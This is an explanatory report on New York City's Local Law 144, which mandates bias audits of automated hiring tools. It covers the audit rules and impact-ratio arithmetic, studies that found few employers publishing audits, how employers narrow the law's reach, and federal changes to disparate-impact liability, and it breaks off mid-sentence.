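# What New York City's mandatory hiring-algorithm audits show about third-party AI auditing

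## What the New York City law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, which it calls "automated employment decision tools" (AEDTs). The usual examples are programs that score résumés or analyse video interviews. An employer may not use an AEDT in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has posted a summary of the results, and candidates who live in the city have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to mandate an independent bias audit of an algorithm.

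The bill dates from February 2020, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in a database of AI laws. It originally put the main duty on vendors, the companies that build or license the tools, which would have had to supply bias audits before selling a product, as Maurer reported in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* (2020). The version that the City Council passed on 10 November 2021 put the duty on employers instead. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law that December, set to take effect on 1 January 2023.

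It was not ready by then. The statute describes a bias audit in two sentences, as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must at least test for disparate impact. Disparate impact is a marked difference in outcomes between groups caused by a practice that looks neutral. DCWP had to work out how to measure this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then commissioner called the bias audit "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept". The agency published one draft rule in September 2022 and another in December, held a hearing on each, issued the final rule in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no amendment to the rule.

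### Deciding whether a tool counts

An employer first decides for itself whether its software is an AEDT. Neither the law nor the rule requires the employer to tell anyone what it decided.

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. To qualify, the process must issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The law gives junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets as examples of tools it does not cover.

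DCWP then tightened both halves of this. Under the final rule, a computer must at least partly identify the inputs to the prediction and how much each one matters. A points scheme whose items and weights a recruiter fixed by hand would fall outside. The rule also limits "substantially assist or replace" to three situations, which the agency illustrated in slides for auditors, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023):

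- The employer relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else. In DCWP's example, résumé software alone determines who gets an interview.
- The employer uses several criteria and gives the tool's output more weight than any other. Here the software and human reviewers both score applicants, and the software's score counts for more.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached. Staff choose ten applicants to interview, say, and the software then strikes out those who are not a "good fit".

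Under the weighting condition, whether software is an AEDT can depend on how much weight an employer gives its score. If a résumé score counts for 40 percent of a decision, an interview for 35 percent and a skills test for 25 percent, the résumé software is an AEDT. If the employer instead weights all three equally, the same software is not an AEDT, because its score no longer outweighs every other criterion. This gives employers a lot of room to avoid the classification, and they have used it.

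The law covers screening at any stage, even when a human makes the final choice. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees whom the employer is considering for promotion. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, according to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must also be located at an office in the city, at least part time, or, if it is fully remote, be associated with an office there. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city. The notice requirement depends on where the candidate lives. If someone who lives in New Jersey applies for a job in Manhattan, the tool needs an audit, but the employer does not have to notify that person.

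### The auditor and the data

If the law covers the tool, the employer needs an independent audit. The final rule requires the auditor to be a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule sets no other conditions for independence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and share the audit with customers, but each customer remains responsible for making sure that a valid audit exists.

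The rules leave much of the auditor's method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing that uses the New York law as its running case, identifies three things left to the auditor or to some future standards body: how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, and how to interpret it. The study treats these as problems for AI auditing in general. DCWP did specify the minimum calculations and, more loosely, the data to use.

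By default, an audit uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use on candidates or employees. The records may come from one employer or from several that use the same tool, and one audit of pooled records can serve many employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. The contributing companies need not have hired for similar jobs, so a bank using a tool for the first time could rely on an audit of warehouse applicants.

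Auditors may use test data, which means anything other than historical data, only when the historical records are too thin for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP did not define that phrase and left the judgment to the auditor. It also set no standards for test data, beyond a duty to explain in the published summary why the auditor used it and where it came from. In one of the rule's examples, however, an employer with three years of adequate records may use those records, alone or pooled with other employers' records, but may not use test data instead.

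DCWP forbids auditors from guessing applicants' demographics in a bias audit, including with the software some companies use to infer race or sex from names. The calculation excludes applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the employer must publish how many there were.

### The arithmetic

For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get that group's impact ratio.

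If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50 percent and 40 percent. The men have the higher selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00 by definition. The women's ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80.

Some tools score people without selecting who advances. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In an example in the final rule, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of the men and 44.7 percent of the women score above the median, which gives the women a ratio of 0.82.

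The auditor repeats all this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The categories are those that US employers already report to the federal government, and the rule's examples use two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations. The categories do not include age or disability. The calculations are mechanical enough to automate, and the auditing firm Eticas.ai has built a software tool to do them, which Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

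Under the four-fifths rule, federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. In the example above, the tool advanced 40 women, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.8. Had it advanced 39, the ratio would be 0.78 and the rule of thumb would flag it. DCWP cited the same section of the federal guidelines as the model for its calculations but did not adopt the 0.8 threshold, so the city's law attaches no consequence to the ratio of 0.33 for Asian women in the "culture fit" example.

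An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided that the summary gives a reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. In the rule's own example of a résumé screener, only one of the 23 impact ratios is below 0.8, the 0.789 for Native American women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, well under 2 percent, so the auditor could omit the only ratio that falls short of the four-fifths rule. Readers could still calculate it from the published rates, but only if they knew to do so. Later mathematical work has found more serious problems with these metrics.

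### Publishing, notifying and doing it again

Before using the tool, the employer must post the results clearly and conspicuously on the employment section of its website, or link to them from there. The posting must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the "distribution date", which is the day the employer began using the tool. The posting must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

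An employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool to assess them, and must tell them which job qualifications and characteristics it will use the tool to assess. The employer can give this notice by letter, by email, in the job posting or on its careers page. DCWP does not require a careers-page notice to mention any particular job, so once the notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on applicants for any later vacancy. The employer must also disclose what type of data it collects for the tool, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it.

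An audit is good for one year. After that the employer must have a new one or stop using the tool.

The law's penalties are modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to give a required notice. Under a literal reading, an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could be fined up to $44,000 for that use, which would hurt a small firm but matter very little to a bank.

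### What the law leaves out

The law requires a yearly audit of hiring tools but does not require the audit to find that they are free of discrimination. When the bill passed, the Associated Press made the understandable mistake of reporting that it would ban hiring tools unless a yearly audit "can show they won't discriminate" (O'Brien, 2021, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*).

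The law sets no pass mark and does not require employers to fix a tool or stop using it after a bad result. DCWP states in its FAQ that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". There is no public register of audits. Employers post them on their own websites and file nothing with the city, so counting them means checking each site. Vendors have no obligations under the law, even where they built the tool, hold the data and arranged the audit.

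The position on human alternatives is stranger. The statute calls for a notice that lets a candidate "request an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's rule then adds that nothing in it requires an employer to provide an alternative process. A candidate may ask, and the employer may say no. (Disabled candidates may have a right to accommodation under other laws.)

A low published ratio might also be used as evidence against the employer under those other laws. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal in New York, and DCWP sends complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 also leaves candidates free to sue. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, separate New York amendments expose an employer to liability for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless the tool is job-related and justified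 by business necessity, and no less discriminatory practice would serve.

### What disclosure was supposed to achieve

The Council attached no statement of purpose to the law, so we can only infer its rationale from its design and from what people said about it. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described it as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. Data & Society emphasized openness, saying that employers would have to account publicly for how their systems treat the real population of job seekers.

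These requirements work together roughly as follows. A candidate follows the link in the notice and sees that a company's tool advances women at 0.6 times the rate of men. She can apply elsewhere or ask for a human reviewer. Because the company has to publish that figure under its own name, it has a reason to demand a better tool from its vendor or switch vendors, and vendors that keep losing customers have a reason to fix their products. The city only has to make sure that the audits are published, and no official has to rule on whether a tool is fair.

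The law's design is inexpensive, but it works only if employers decide that the law applies to them, candidates find the audit and have other jobs to turn to, and the impact ratio reflects how the tool treats people.

Cahn (2020), who led the privacy group S.T.O.P., testified on an early version of the bill that a company whose audit found bias "could freely sell its product by carrying out this pro forma step". In a joint letter, *Int. 1894-2020* (S.T.O.P., 2020), civil rights and labour organisations asked the Council to require employers and vendors to remedy the disparities they measured and consider less discriminatory alternatives. The Council required the measurement but neither of these further steps.

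Levine, who now runs DCWP, also has little faith in disclosure as a remedy. In *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), Levine urged an audience of lawyers to reject the idea that "the solution to vast power asymmetries is more disclosure", and argued for plain prohibitions and minimum standards instead. Levine was talking about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, not about hiring audits, but Local Law 144, which Levine now enforces, is a disclosure law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement from the agency and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs.

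## Searches of employer websites: how many audits were published

In autumn 2023, about four months into enforcement, Wright and colleagues organised 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers for published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5 percent. This figure is not a compliance rate, mostly because of how the law works.

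### The student search

Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports ran the project jointly, according to *New Research*, Consumer Reports' plain-language account of the work. The researchers began with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. They added the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and the employers found in a pilot search that summer. After removing businesses that had no US presence or were too far from New York, they had 511 left and drew 391 of these at random.

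The students earned extra credit in a large lecture course and had an hour of training. They then searched as a job seeker might, spending no more than 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, each student searched one employer, with two students assigned to each employer, and then three more with less overlap, for about 620 searches in all. The researchers told them to record anything that might conceivably count and later discarded what did not. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything, and received two more audit reports as a result.

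| Employers searched | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had both documents. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports. None came from an employment agency, though the law also covers agencies.

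The notice count is probably too low. To protect the students from any consequences, the researchers did not let them submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants by email or post, as DCWP's rule allows. This may explain why some employers had posted a report but no notice. It does not explain why an employer would post a notice but no report, because the report has to be public.

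The sample also leans heavily towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and so towards professional jobs. Shops, warehouses and restaurants hire very differently, and a search of their websites might well find a different proportion publishing audits.

For employers of this kind, 5 percent is if anything too high an estimate of how many had posted an audit, because the pool included employers the researchers already knew about. Their pilot search had found 14 employers with audit reports. If all 14 stayed in the pool of 511, a random draw of 391 would be expected to include about 11 of them. Without those 11, the search would have found seven reports among 380 employers, or roughly 2 percent. Excluding all 11 overcorrects, since some of the 14 probably recruit at Cornell and would have been in the pool anyway.

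### Other counts, before and since

The pilot search started a week after enforcement began. By the end of the first month, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, 14 from employers and five from vendors. The law does not require vendors to publish anything.

In September 2023 a trade journal, the *Cybersecurity Law Report*, found five companies with public audit results: Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley, NBC Universal, The Hartford and Frito-Lay. Its informal search, described in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023), covered the city's 20 largest employers, plus companies that auditors listed as clients, and used tips from lawyers and auditors. K.C. Halm, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, told the journal, "I'm surprised we haven't seen more of these audits published".

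*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, has the most thorough collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it, searching periodically for 18 months from July 2023. They checked careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and ran keyword searches that they refined as they learned how the reports were usually worded. One audit on an auditor's site sometimes led them to several more by the same firm. They found 44 audit reports published by early November 2024. The reports came from 31 organisations, a few of them vendors, and contained 116 separate audits, each covering one tool and one position.

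They also warn that they probably missed some audits. Several employers and auditors had replaced the old audit with the new year's at the same web address, so the earlier version was available only to people who had saved a copy. One report disappeared from its website before the team had preserved it properly, and they had to drop it from the dataset.

Newer figures are scarce. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, who write for the auditing firm DCI Consulting Group, describe a state inspection of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. They report that the agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits. DCWP, which enforces the law, relied on publications by Cornell and the ACLU to identify these companies, so the figure includes only companies that others had already found.

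No search on the scale of the earlier two seems to have followed. The ACLU's public tracker might hold a later number, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, lists the tracker as active without giving a total. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees, which is a separate question from how many employers publish audits.

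| Date | Who counted | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2023 | Wright and colleagues, pilot | Audit reports | 19 (14 from employers, 5 from vendors) |
| 13 September 2023 | Fleischer-Black | Companies with public audit results | 5 |
| October to November 2023 | Wright and colleagues, main search | Employers with an audit report, of 391 searched | 18 |
| July 2023 to early November 2024 | Gerchick and colleagues | Audit reports | 44 |
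| Same period | Gerchick and colleagues | Audits of one tool for one position | 116 |
| Same period | Gerchick and colleagues | Organisations with a posted audit, including some vendors | 31 |
| July 2023 to June 2025 | Timko and Schmidt, on DCWP's review | Companies with published audits, from existing lists | 32 |

The searches covered different places and counted different things, so these numbers do not form a trend. The September 2023 count of five is lower than August's 19 because a journalist looked in fewer places. The 18 and the 116 from a year later are not comparable because the 18 are employers and the 116 are audits, and a single report can contain several audits.

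Of the 44 reports in the ACLU-led dataset, 25 date from 2023 and 19 from 2024. The team matched 13 of the 2023 reports to a 2024 successor but found none for the other 12, and only about six of the 2024 reports were new. The collection stopped in early November, so a few late renewals may be missing. Even so, the dataset shows no sign that publishing audits was becoming more common in the second year.

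Gerchick and colleagues also checked their list against the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and found audits for about 2 percent of them, or roughly ten companies. They compared this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software. These figures don't show how many companies failed to publish a required audit. Applicant-tracking software often includes automated scoring, but a company can use it just to store applications, and not every Fortune 500 company is hiring in New York.

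### Null compliance

An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has broken the law, because the duty to publish depends on what software the employer uses and how much weight it gives the output, and the employer does not have to disclose either. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows, and the employer itself may know whether it is complying.

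They list seven explanations for a missing document, which have quite different legal consequences under DCWP's rules:

- The employer uses no AEDT, so it has nothing to publish.
- The employer uses one and has never heard of the law. This is a violation all the same.
- The employer uses hiring software but has decided that the law does not cover it. This is lawful if the employer has read the definition correctly.
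- The employer accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor, or waiting for one to finish. It is in violation if it uses the tool in the meantime.
- The employer has an audit and is keeping it off the website to limit its legal risk, which is a violation.
- The employer notifies candidates by email or post, so there is no notice to see on the website. This is lawful, but it cannot excuse a missing audit.
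- The employer has posted the documents somewhere obscure. Whether this breaks the law depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that the audit be "clear and conspicuous".

All seven can look exactly the same to a student with a browser and half an hour.

This is why the 18 reports do not give a compliance rate. The rate is the share of covered employers that published an audit, and nobody outside the companies knows how many employers are covered. The search would have found the same 18 reports whether compliance was 100 percent (if only those 18 of the 391 employers used an AEDT), 9 percent (if 200 did) or a little under 5 percent (if all 391 did).

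The number of covered employers that published audits is also uncertain, because some of the 18 may not have been required to. Wright and colleagues point out that some firms comply with rules that do not apply to them, out of caution or to protect their reputation. One employer in their study posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. The true compliance rate could therefore be below 5 percent. If four of the 18 had published voluntarily and 50 employers were covered, the rate would be 14 out of 50, or 28 percent.

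*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, mistakenly cites the Cornell search as having examined "391 covered employers". Nobody established that those employers were covered, and 124 of them were not advertising a job in New York when the students looked.

The low counts still matter. Fleischer-Black cites studies in which roughly 75 percent of large companies use automated hiring tools of the kind the law was meant to cover. If that is roughly right, many New York employers must be using such tools without a public audit. Some will be breaking the law and others will have found a lawful way around it, but applicants go without a public audit in both cases. For anyone who wants to know how these tools treat people, the small number of published audits is a failure whatever the compliance rate.

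Null compliance also makes changes over time hard to interpret. If twice as many employers posted audits next year, more of them might be obeying the law, or more might have started using AEDTs. It is also unclear why 12 reports from 2023 had no successor. Those employers may have stopped using the tool, changed how much weight they gave its score, ignored the deadline or posted the new audit where the researchers did not look.

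Enforcement that relies on public complaints has the same difficulty. A rejected applicant who finds no audit has no good way to tell whether the employer broke the law. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints to DCWP.

### Whether applicants can find and use the reports

The law relies on applicants being able to find and read the audits. Students who found no notice had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for one, and those who found no audit report had clicked through an average of 19. The documents that were found appeared in website footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable PDFs. The ACLU of Florida said it created the public tracker because the audits were "quite difficult to locate".

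The page counts may overstate how hard published audits are to find, because most of these employers may have had none, and a search for something that does not exist will always be long. The students' mistakes are more telling. Of the records they submitted as possible audit reports, only 31 percent were audit reports, and another 20 percent were notices to candidates. The rest included other disclosures common on large employers' websites, such as privacy notices, financial audits, diversity reports and studies of bias in pay. The students were told to submit anything plausible, which inflates the error rate. But they also had an hour of training and, unlike most applicants, knew that bias audits existed.

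Some of what they took for notices said the reverse of what a notice should say. The employer was announcing that it did not use AEDTs, or that it did not rely on them alone. (The second statement does not by itself get an employer out of the law.)

Unlike the students, real applicants may get an email notice from an employer, so they would at least know that a tool was involved. But they also have far more searching to do. Someone who applies for 50 jobs and spends the full 30 minutes on each employer's website will search for 25 hours and find no audit on most of the sites.

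Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they collected explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A typical report was a PDF that named the auditor, employer and vendor and gave tables of selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios, with very little commentary. The rules do not even require auditors to explain that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used.

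Better writing would fix some of this, but applicants would still lack the comparison they most need. Suppose a woman reads that a tool advances women at 0.7 times the rate of men. Whether she should ask for a human reviewer depends on how the company's human reviewers treat women, which no law requires the company to disclose. They could easily treat women worse than the tool does. She also can't be sure of avoiding the tool unless she doesn't apply, because the employer may refuse her request.

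Consumer Reports concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the documents. This evidence supports that conclusion, which means applicants are not putting pressure on employers, and through them on vendors, as they were supposed to.

Disclosure can sometimes work even if few members of the public read it, because journalists, researchers and competitors do. Companies in New York were thinking about such readers. James Sherer, a partner at the law firm BakerHostetler, told Fleischer-Black that litigators, competitors or anyone else could collect the details of published audits. This puts pressure on employers, but they can avoid it by not publishing, and auditors have said that some of their clients chose not to publish.

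## How employers place themselves outside the law

After the student search, Wright and colleagues surveyed the employers by email. In the second of two rounds, they sent 387 emails and gave employers 22 days to answer. Twenty-six completed the survey, and 23 of them said Local Law 144 did not apply to them. The other three said it applied in some way, and two of them supplied a bias audit. One company said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs.

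Only about 7 percent of the sample took part, and an employer that was breaking the law had good reason to ignore a survey from a consumer group. The 23 may also include both companies that have no hiring software and companies that have software they consider exempt. The survey therefore can't reliably show how common each explanation is. Lawyers and auditors have described the reasoning in more detail, mostly to Fleischer-Black in the law's first months. Together, these sources describe seven ways to avoid a public audit or to publish one without accepting that the law requires it.

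| What the employer does | Status under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Gives the tool's output no more weight than some other criterion | Lawful, if the employer really decides that way |
| Has a person make the final decision | Doubtful, and a breach if the tool alone rejects people earlier on |
| Switches the tool off for New York jobs | Lawful |
| Publishes an audit but denies that the law applies | Lawful |
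| Commissions an audit and does not post it | A breach, if the employer uses a covered tool |
| Shows the audit only to candidates | A breach, if the employer uses a covered tool |
| Takes a posted report down | A breach until six months after the last use of a covered tool |

### Changing how much the score counts

Companies told several of Fleischer-Black's interviewees that the software helps but does not outweigh everything else. Paul White, whose firm Resolution Economics audits workforce practices, said that several clients put their audits aside after DCWP issued the final rule in April 2023. They told him that "they had enough substantial human involvement".

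An employer may need to make only a tiny change. Suppose a résumé score counts for 36 percent of a decision, an interview for 34 percent and a skills test for 30 percent. If the employer moves one percentage point from the résumé score to the interview, both count for 35 percent and the software is no longer an AEDT, though hardly any applicant would get a different result.

The rule does not define a "criterion" either. If the software's score counts for 40 percent and the interview and skills test for 35 and 25, an employer could relabel the last two as one "assessment" worth 60 percent. Every applicant's total would stay the same, but the software would no longer have the largest weight. DCWP might reject such an obvious manoeuvre if it learned of it. Many recruiters probably don't use numerical weights, so the employer can say that the score is one factor among several, and no record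 would contradict this.

### Leaving the last word to a person

Vendors and employers have also argued that they are exempt because a human reviews the software's rankings and makes the final decision. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist at New York University who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, described this argument to SHRM, the trade association for human-resources staff, in early 2024. In its article, SHRM itself wrote that the law had ended up covering only tools used "without any human oversight". This is wrong, because under DCWP's rule, software whose score outweighs the human reviewers' scores is an AEDT no matter how many humans are involved.

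The argument is weakest when the software screens applicants first. K.C. Halm, the Davis Wright Tremaine partner, described to Fleischer-Black a tool that leaves only 30 résumés for people to read. If 400 people applied, the software's output was the only factor in rejecting the other 370, even if a human then chose among the 30. Halm's example closely resembles DCWP's own first example of a covered tool.

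Employers can partly defend their claim to be outside the law. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at Luminos Law, said that recruiters often will not read the lowest-ranked applications, but that employers deny trusting the scores blindly. Recruiters sometimes look further down the list because the software ranks only a few people highly or their keywords fail to find people with the right skills. This supports an employer's claim if its recruiters do it regularly, but the claim is weak if they never look below the cut.

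Knockout questions, such as one that rejects anyone without a required licence, raise a similar difficulty. James Sherer of BakerHostetler thought a published audit could be required if a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm combined enough of these questions, but it was unclear how many would be enough.

### Switching the tool off for New York

The company that told Wright and colleagues it did not use its tools for New York jobs acted lawfully, because the law covers only jobs connected with an office in the city. Kumarasamy had seen other companies discuss doing the same but did not know whether any had.

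Treating New York as a special case is awkward for a large employer. Keith Ybanez, a lawyer at Husch Blackwell, pointed out that many companies cannot easily do so because the city is too big an economic centre. Sherer added that New York's applicants are unusually diverse, so removing them from the pool might make a company's bias figures look worse, which could matter if other places pass similar laws.

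### Audits that employers publish reluctantly, withhold or remove

The employer that posted its audit under a disclaimer denying that its tool was an AEDT broke no rule. Posting the audit met the publication requirement if the law covered the tool, and was voluntary otherwise. The disclaimer also makes it easier to stop publishing the following year without appearing to admit a violation. But an employer that believes its own disclaimer might not notify candidates, which would break the law if the tool were covered.

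Withheld audits are more serious. *Null Compliance* reports that multiple auditors, interviewed for a companion study, said clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. An employer that keeps using the tool without a posted audit breaks the law, though one that drops it immediately after a bad result does not. The auditors' accounts are second-hand and give no count of how often this happened, but auditors know who their clients are and have little commercial reason to invent such stories. They also said that many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. If so, withheld audits are likely to show worse results than published ones.

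White's clients may be a different case. They set their audits aside because they concluded that the final rule did not cover their tools. If they were right, the law did not require them to publish anything.

Sherer suspected that some companies were reading "publish" narrowly and giving the audit summary only to applicants. The argument for this reading is that employment law normally governs a company's dealings with its applicants, so the summary is meant for them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement to post the results on the employer's website.

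Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken its report down before their study began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic categories. The employer did not reply when they asked about it. It may have stopped using AEDTs in New York, but DCWP's rule requires a report to stay up for six months after the tool's last use. The student searches began on 24 October 2023, less than four months after the rule took effect, so the removal seems to have been lawful only if the employer had stopped using the tool before July or the law had never covered it.

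### How the definition got narrower

The Council's definition was fairly broad, and it exempted tools that did not even "support" hiring or promotion decisions. Seyfarth (2022), a law firm that represents employers, quoted the definition in a letter to DCWP, complained that it was still ambiguous about which computational processes it covered, and wanted the agency to identify them.

DCWP's first draft, in September 2022, introduced the three situations that now define "substantially assist or replace". Supporters and opponents of regulation agreed that the draft narrowed the law. Mondaq's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law*, a legal note, said it narrowed some of the law's broader language. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that the proposed interpretation was narrower than the statute.

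The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked DCWP to narrow the definition further by deleting the third situation, in which an employer uses the software's output to overrule other conclusions. The Chamber said its proposals would give employers more certainty. In a second letter, it called AI essential for streamlining the review and vetting of potential employees (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023).

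DCWP kept the third situation but narrowed it. The September draft covered output used to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, while the revised version covers only output used to overrule them. If a recruiter ranks a candidate fifth and the software's score moves her to twelfth, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion, but the employer can argue that it hasn't overruled it. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *CDT Comments on NYC's Revised AEDT Rules* (2023) that the new definitions limited the law's scope "even further". The change went in the direction the Chamber wanted, but the letters don't establish that the Chamber's request caused it.

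Data & Society made the most damaging objection, that in most tools on the market, software sorts and scores applicants and a human makes the final decision. A rule limited to software that entirely or predominantly replaces human judgment would therefore miss most of the people algorithms score. Data & Society asked DCWP to cover any algorithmic scoring and focus less on the technique behind it.

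The agency did extend the law to more kinds of software. Earlier drafts of the rule applied only to software whose inputs and parameters had been refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. The final rule dropped this condition, a change that National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* listed as an expansion of the law's scope. But employers can still place themselves outside the law by giving the software's score slightly less weight.

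Employers reasonably complained about uncertainty. Amanda Blair, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told SHRM that human-resources departments faced a huge burden working out what their tools did and whether the definition covered them. The narrower wording did not remove this uncertainty. In September 2023 Ybanez still saw "room for debate" about what counted as substantial assistance, and Halm did not know how many applications a tool could discard before the law applied.

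A broader definition could have been clearer. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. An employer could then tell whether the law applied by looking at the software. Many more employers would have to pay for audits, including some that barely look at the score. That expense seems justified, because the law's main difficulty is that nobody can tell whom it covers.

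### What it costs to publish and what it costs not to

Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. (The lower cap on a first violation makes the strict figure $546,500 for one unaudited tool, and the law does not make clear whether violations multiply by tool, applicant or job posting.)

They argue that a discrimination suit could cost much more. The algorithmic case they cite cost less: iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants, settled with the federal government for $365,000 in 2023. Large class actions can cost far more. But an employer also has to consider how likely each outcome is, and in early 2024 a city spokesperson told SHRM that DCWP had received no complaints.

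Suppose an employer has an audit with a low ratio and puts its chance of the maximum fine at 1 percent a year, which makes its expected fine $5,475. Hiding the audit is cheaper if publishing it would raise the yearly chance of an iTutorGroup-sized settlement by more than 1.5 percentage points. If a suit would cost $2 million, an increase of less than 0.3 points is enough. These probabilities are invented, but hiding the audit stays cheaper unless a fine is rather likely or a suit is very unlikely.

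A good audit result does little to change this. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still be sued, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for results disclosed under a local law. Publishing a good result might please some applicants, but it also gives litigators new data.

An employer does better to change the weights before commissioning an audit than to hide the audit afterward, because it then faces no fine, pays no auditor and never creates a low ratio for anyone to find. Blair described to SHRM a milder "wait-and-see approach", in which employers hold off disclosing until the city enforces the law in earnest. Guru Sethupathy, whose company FairNow sells audits, called narrow scope, compulsory publication and small fines "a perfect combination to elicit noncompliance".

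The chance of a fine may now be higher. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that DCWP began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first real fines, but Mills doesn't name an employer or an amount. More enforcement makes withholding an audit riskier. It has much less effect on an employer that has lawfully reweighted its criteria, so it might simply lead more employers to do the same.

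### The federal retreat from disparate impact

When the law took effect, an employer that published a low ratio had to worry about the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law. Employers have much less reason to worry now. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other agencies to make disparate-impact claims a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

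The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions to federal agencies, went further on 9 June 2026 in answering a question from the EEOC's chair about Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. Those guidelines include the 1978 selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

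The opinion still allows disparate-impact claims, but makes them very hard to win:

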